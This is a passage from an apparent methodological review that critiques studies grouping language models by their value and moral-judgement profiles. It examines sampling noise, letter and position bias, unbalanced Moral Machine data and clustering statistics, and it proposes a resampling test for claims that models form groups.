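Rahman and Salam used the symmetrised Kullback-Leibler distance (half the version given earlier) to compare their 17 models, and built a tree with average linkage. They concluded that models cluster by developer rather than by geography, and that two broad groups form at distances of about 0.01 to 0.05. One group contains the models from Google, OpenAI, xAI, Cohere and Qwen, and the other contains those from Anthropic, Meta, Perplexity, Mistral and DeepSeek.

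The paper did not test whether other dilemmas would produce the same tree, or whether models without groups would produce a similar one. But we can work out how much of a distance could be noise. If two models had the same preferences over the ten possible answers and each gave 2,182 independent answers, the distance between them would average 9/2,182 = 0.0041, where 9 is the number of possible answers minus one. It would exceed 0.0078 in about 5% of cases.

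| Pair | Same developer | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 and GPT-4.1 | no | 0.0032 |
| Llama-3.3 and Llama-4 | yes | 0.0033 |
| Two models with identical preferences | | 0.0041 on average |
| Gemini-2.0 and Gemini-2.5 | yes | 0.0103 |
| Claude-3.7 and Claude-4 | yes | 0.0398 |

The two Llama models are as close as two samples from a single model might be, which fits the claim about developers. But Microsoft's Phi-4 and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 are just as close. The two Claude models are twelve times as far apart as the two Llamas, and sampling noise can't explain that. Their distance is also near the top of the range of distances at which the broad groups form. Cutting the tree at 0.03, for instance, would separate the two Claudes into different groups.

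The claim is also based on few cases. The 17 models come from at least 12 developers, so at most five developers can have more than one. Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each have two or more, and each developer's models seem to be in the same broad group. If we divided the 17 models at random into groups of eight and nine, the two models in each of four given pairs would be in the same group about 5% of the time, so this is modest evidence that models from the same developer resemble each other. The evidence against grouping by geography is weaker. Part of it is that the two Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Qwen, are in different groups, but a random split would separate two given models about half the time.

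There is no good evidence for the two broad groups. Any tree has two branches at the top, and these models may differ mainly by degree. All 17 chose the Nordic answer most often, from 16.1% of the time for Cohere's Command R to 30.6% for Claude-4 Sonnet. Rahman and Salam write that preferences "vary in magnitude, but not in direction", which fits a gradient better than two groups.

Part of that gradient might not even concern values. The study rotated the ten answers so that each appeared equally often in every position. This prevents a habit of picking the first answer from looking like a preference for one culture, but the habit still makes a model's choices look more even. If a model shared Claude-4 Sonnet's preferences but chose by position alone half the time, its Nordic share would be

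0.5 · 30.6% + 0.5 · 10% = 20.3%

which is almost exactly the average of the 17 models (20.2%). Position effects were small when Rahman and Salam pooled all the models, but pooling can hide opposite habits. Each model's own position bias would be more informative.

### A tree of moral scores

Mohammadi, Papadopoulou and colleagues built trees of about 20 models, most of them old or small by 2025 standards. Each model's profile was its moral score for every combination of country and topic, using either 55 countries and 19 topics from the World Values Survey or 39 countries and 8 topics from a Pew survey. The trees are based on the correlation distance between these profiles.

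The trees only partly group models by family. In the World Values Survey tree, three sizes of GPT-2 are close together, but Llama3-8B groups with Bloom and OPT-125. In the Pew tree, the original GPT-2 groups with Gemma-9, a much newer and larger model, and Llama2-70 groups with Falcon3-7B and GPT-NeoX20. If these groups reflected stable moral outlooks, they should depend less on which survey the topics came from.

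The profiles contain less information than their length suggests. A related study, *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (Mohammadi, Meijer and colleagues, 2025), reports the scores of a small version of BLOOM in more detail. Its average scores for five topics ranged from 0.42 to 0.87, but the standard deviation between countries for any one topic was only about 0.05, so the name of the country hardly affected the score. If other models behave the same way, the Pew tree compares them on little more than eight numbers. Among 20 unrelated models with eight numbers each, about five of the 190 pairs would correlate above 0.7 by chance.

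The researchers also didn't score all the models the same way. OpenAI's chat models gave direct ratings because their token probabilities were not available, while the local models had scores based on probabilities. Mohammadi, Papadopoulou and colleagues warn that this rules out a direct comparison, but the tree includes both groups of models. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o may resemble each other, and differ from most of the rest, partly because of how the researchers scored them.

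### Models and human archetypes

Zhang and colleagues placed their models among the five human archetypes from the World Values Survey. Most of the leading closed models were closest to the Dynamic Challenger, the rarest archetype among people. The researchers interpret this as "value crystallization", in which training concentrates models at one extreme of human values.

Nine of the 12 closed models in the paper's main table are nearest to the Dynamic Challenger archetype, but six of those nine are from OpenAI. The result is much less striking when counted by developer. Three of the six developers (OpenAI, DeepSeek and Kimi's developer) are on the Dynamic Challenger's side, Google and Doubao's developer are not, and Anthropic has one model on each side.

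A difference in archetype can reflect only a small difference in values, as with the two Anthropic models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 is nearest to the Dynamic Challenger and Claude Opus 4.6 to Conventional Authority, but both have the same three leading values (stimulation, achievement and conformity), with the first two in reverse order. The models may be on opposite sides of a boundary between the two archetypes.

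A model can be far from even its nearest archetype. Gemini 2.5-Pro is also assigned to Conventional Authority, but it is 1.505 from the human mean while the archetype is 0.316 from it, so the two are at least 1.505 − 0.316 = 1.19 apart. By comparison, people are on average 0.527 from the human mean. Gemini's top three values are universalism, hedonism and benevolence, and only universalism is among the archetype's top three.

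The broader finding, that models lie apart from human populations, has better support. On a measure that compares both averages and spreads, the largest distance between two countries was 0.484, and most models were further than that from their closest country. This comparison used the ten value scores rather than the UMAP plot, so the plot's tendency to exaggerate gaps can't explain the result. But the scores are uncentred, so a model would also move away from the human average simply by agreeing with most statements. A gap between models and people also doesn't imply that the models form groups.

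### Answers that depend on letters and order

All these profiles assume that a model's answers reflect the content of the options. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested this on 43 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, with 25 questions from the American Community Survey about matters such as employment and health insurance. They measured each model's bias towards the letter A by presenting the options in different orders and computing

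A-bias = P(model picks the option labelled A) − 1/k

where k here is the number of options. Every model had a substantial bias, and small models often gave nearly all their probability to one letter.

Averaging over the different orders removes the bias. The base models, which had only learned to predict text, then gave almost equal probability to every option, whatever the question. Models trained to follow instructions varied more from question to question, but their answers were still spread more evenly across the options than those of any human population in the comparison.

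Letter bias can create groups on its own. Suppose two models have no opinion on yes/no questions, but one picks A 90% of the time and the other 50%. If "yes" always comes first, the distance between them on Rahman and Salam's measure is 0.44, eleven times the distance between the two Claudes. Randomizing the order reduces the distance to 0. Because this bias tends to be stronger in small models, a tree built from questions with a fixed answer order may group models by size, which could be mistaken for a difference in values.

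Evenly spread answers also affect comparisons with people, because a model that chooses each answer equally often will look most like whichever human group is most divided. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that this explained which demographic groups models seemed to represent, on both opinion surveys and the census questions. The census questions are an odd test of a model's values because they ask about things a model doesn't have, such as health insurance. But the result on opinion surveys means that a "closest group" can be an artefact even when the questions concern values.

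### Moral preferences in unbalanced data

*Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) found similar problems in an earlier study by Kazuhiro Takemoto, which gave Moral Machine dilemmas to language models. Each prompt described two outcomes, "Case 1" and "Case 2", and asked which was better. When Oh and Demberg changed the labels to "(A)" and "(B)", almost all of Llama 2's apparent preferences reversed.

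The dilemmas themselves were part of the reason, because the program that generated them had not balanced the two cases. Of 8,317 dilemmas about species, the option favouring pets was Case 1 in 6,278. A model that always answered "Case 1" would therefore seem to prefer pets to humans by

6,278/8,317 − 2,039/8,317 = 0.51

on a scale from −1 to 1. In dilemmas between passengers and pedestrians, each side always had the same label, so always choosing one label would look like the strongest possible preference.

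With balanced data, two versions of the open model OLMo had preferences close to zero on many dimensions. One of them chose Case 2 in 99% of dilemmas. Larger models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B, kept preferences on several dimensions, but these often differed from the ones Takemoto reported.

Some answers still changed when Oh and Demberg made small changes to the balanced dilemmas without changing their meaning. The table shows the share of answers that changed.

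| Change to the prompt | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| "Case 1" and "Case 2" become "(A)" and "(B)" | 53% | 20% |
| the two labels swap | 65% | 37% |
| the two outcomes swap places | 52% | 19% |
| two vertical bars separate the parts | 25% | 11% |
| the instruction ends in a question mark | 69% | 11% |

These results are relevant to the largest grouping of models by Moral Machine preferences. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (bin Ahmad and Takemoto, 2024) tested 52 models with scenarios generated by the earlier method. The Claude family split into two groups. Claude 3 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Haiku favoured passengers over pedestrians (−0.4), while Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured pedestrians (0.5). Gemini 1.5 Flash's score on the same preference changed from −0.7 to 0.7 between two releases.

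A change of favourite label could produce such a reversal without any change in values, but it probably can't explain the whole split among the Claude models. In the unbalanced data, a model that always chose one label would appear to prefer passengers and fit people, and a model that always chose the other would appear to prefer pedestrians and less fit people. The first group of Claude models favoured passengers and less fit people, a combination that neither habit would produce. Some of the difference is therefore probably real, but we would need balanced scenarios to know how much.

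If the split is real, it is evidence against grouping models by developer. Sonnet and Haiku swapped sides between version 3 and version 3.5. By contrast, the GPT-4 versions from March 2023 to January 2024 had nearly the same preferences.

### Replies, and the consistency of newer models

In the table above, Llama 3.1 70B changed far fewer answers than Llama 2 7B, but a fifth of its answers still depended on whether the options were called cases or letters. These results only partly support the objection that the evidence on noise mostly concerns old or small models.

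Changed answers also matter less if most of them cancel out, as in the example of raters who label the same tweets twice. But a preference for one letter pushes every answer toward that letter, so asking more questions doesn't reduce it. Researchers also have to balance the order and labels of the answer options.

Zhang and colleagues offer a different defence. They accept that a model's answers vary between prompts, but find that the answers stay around a centre that differs between models. They therefore describe each model by a distribution instead of a point. This is a sensible way to treat variable answers, and the spread they report, which measures how widely a model's profiles scatter on the UMAP plot, can be informative.

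| Model | Spread |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.099 |
| GPT-4o | 0.116 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.080 |
| GPT-5 | 0.150 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.453 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.480 |

According to the study, profiles become more concentrated with each generation from GPT-2 to GPT-5. But in this table, GPT-5 has the largest spread of the GPT models, and the two Claude models from 2026 have the largest spreads overall. Newer models are therefore not necessarily more consistent on this measure.

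A large spread isn't always a fault, since the background descriptions varied things such as economic pressure and risk to the community, which might change people's priorities too. But a large spread makes a single position less meaningful. In one test, a prompt written to raise Qwen2.5-7B's score for power moved it from 0.44 to 0.85. That change of 0.41 in one value is nearly as large as the greatest distance between two countries across all ten values.

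A model's internal activations can be more stable than its answers. Arif and colleagues recorded the activations of three models just before they answered, and used them to compute how far apart each model placed the 75 countries. They then added a false statement about local customs to the prompt. The share of Llama-3.1-8B's free answers that matched the true custom fell from 58.2% to 17.6%, but the distances between countries hardly changed (a correlation of 0.96 with the original distances). The correlation was 0.86 for Qwen-3.5-27B and 0.66 for Gemma-3-12B. These activations reflect what a model has learned about countries rather than its own values. Still, the result suggests that unstable answers don't prove that a model's internal representations are unstable too.

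### Whether models reproduce groups of countries

Researchers also group countries using profiles supplied by a language model, and ask whether these groups match the ones found in surveys.

Mohammadi, Meijer and colleagues ran k-means on countries' average answers to moral questions and used the silhouette score to choose the number of groups. They then divided the countries into the same number of groups using the scores of each of five small models, none with more than 774 million parameters. With two surveys and three sets of topics, this gave 30 comparisons. Most of the adjusted Rand indices between the human and model groupings were close to 0. The highest was 0.291, for a small Qwen model on all topics of the World Values Survey, but the same model scored about −0.01 on both the most and the least controversial topics.

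The low scores are weak evidence that the models knew nothing about the countries, because comparing groups discards much of the information. Suppose countries lie on a gradient in both the survey and the model, and their positions correlate at 0.5. If we cut each gradient at its mean, the expected adjusted Rand index is only about

((2/π) · arcsin 0.5)² = 0.11

An index near 0.1 can therefore hide a moderately good picture of the world.

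Some countries may also have been mistakenly grouped by how many people declined to answer the survey. The researchers replaced missing answers with 0 before averaging, on a scale from 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always justifiable), so a missing answer counts as stronger disapproval than "never". If 30% of a country's respondents don't answer and the rest average 4, the country's score drops to 2.8. On the study's scale from −1 to 1, this is a drop of 0.27, compared with a standard deviation between countries of 0.35 for euthanasia.

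Arif and colleagues compared distances between countries directly, so they didn't have to choose how many groups to use. For each of the 903 pairs of 43 countries, they computed one distance from the models' activations and another from 35 numbers based on the World Values Survey. To control for geography, they removed from both distances the part that map distance and region or subregion membership could predict.

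| Model | Correlation with survey distances | After removing geography |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| Qwen-3.5-27B | 0.52 | 0.44 |

The significance test shuffled whole countries rather than single pairs. None of the 2,000 shuffles produced as much agreement as the real data (p = 0.0005). Chance and location therefore don't fully explain the agreement, though shared language, religion or wealth could explain some of the rest.

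The three models also agreed with each other about which countries are alike (correlations from 0.70 to 0.86) more than they agreed with the survey. Arif and colleagues attribute this to how the models' training texts describe countries. Their agreement is therefore a reason not to count the models as three independent confirmations.

Agreement with the survey could also come from how the situations were written. Each country's position is an average over situations written for that country, based on its profile in an online guide to cultures. If the guide describes two countries similarly, their situations will be similar, and a model could place the countries close together even if it had learned nothing about either. The researchers also recorded activations for the same situations without the country's name, and elsewhere in the paper they subtract these to isolate what the name adds.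 The comparison with the survey should use the same subtraction to test for this.

These results don't show that models contain groups of countries. Two countries in the same region were 72% to 81% as far apart as two from different regions, so the regions must overlap considerably or lie close together. The same kind of result would appear if countries varied gradually across the world without forming distinct groups.

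### A minimal test for groups of models

Researchers can question models again much more cheaply than they can resurvey people or countries, so a study that claims to find groups of models could include the following test.

1. Put every question to every model several times, with different wordings, labels and random seeds, and with each option equally often in each position.
2. Divide the prompts at random into two halves and compute a separate profile for each model from each half.
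3. Compare the distances between models with the distances between the two halves of the same model.
4. Resample the questions and the repeated answers, rebuild the tree each time, and count how often each group returns.
5. Compare the groups with those in simulated models that have family resemblance but no other groups.

For the third step, we can subtract the noise from each distance. If A and B are two models, and the numbers refer to the halves,

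corrected distance = d(A₁, B₂) − ½ · [d(A₁, A₂) + d(B₁, B₂)]

This works for squared Euclidean distance and approximately for small Kullback-Leibler distances. If sampling were the only noise in CCD-Bench, the correction would be about 0.004. The two Llamas would then be indistinguishable, and the Claudes would still be about 0.036 apart. Changing the wording would add noise that can't be measured from a single run, so the real correction could be much larger.

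*Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* (2026) has a good design for the fourth step. In each of 10,000 resamples, it draws topics with replacement and uses the same topics for all models, which matters because an unusual topic can shift all the models together. It then redraws the repeated responses separately within each model, language and topic. The study also repeats its analysis leaving out each pair of topics in turn, which would show if one topic were responsible for a group.

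Passing the first four steps would establish that models differ reliably, which a gradient or a few families could also explain. For the fifth step, a simpler null than the family tree described earlier is

profile = average of all models + developer's deviation + version's deviation + noise

where each deviation comes from a single bell-shaped distribution, with a spread estimated from the data. For shares that add up to 100%, the analyst can apply this to their logarithms and rescale the results.

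Such a null already produces small, tight groups. If developers account for three quarters of the variance, the root-mean-square distance between two models from the same developer will be half that between two models from different developers. On a Kullback-Leibler measure, which behaves like a squared distance when differences are small, they will be a quarter as far apart. This is enough to support a claim that models from the same developer resemble each other, but showing that models fall into two larger groups, each including several developers, requires a wider gap than usually appears between the simulated developer families.

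The developer's share of the variance is hard to estimate from 17 models, because so few of them share a developer. It would help to include several versions from each developer and to record where a model learned from another company's model, since that also makes models related. More developers would still be needed, because a sample of only a dozen would reveal only a very wide gap between schools, and a negative result would be weak evidence against smaller gaps.

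Researchers also need to repeat the test when new versions come out. Zhang and colleagues found that successive releases in the same family have different value profiles, and they recommend always reporting the version. A developer can replace a model overnight without changing its name, whereas a country's values usually take years to change.
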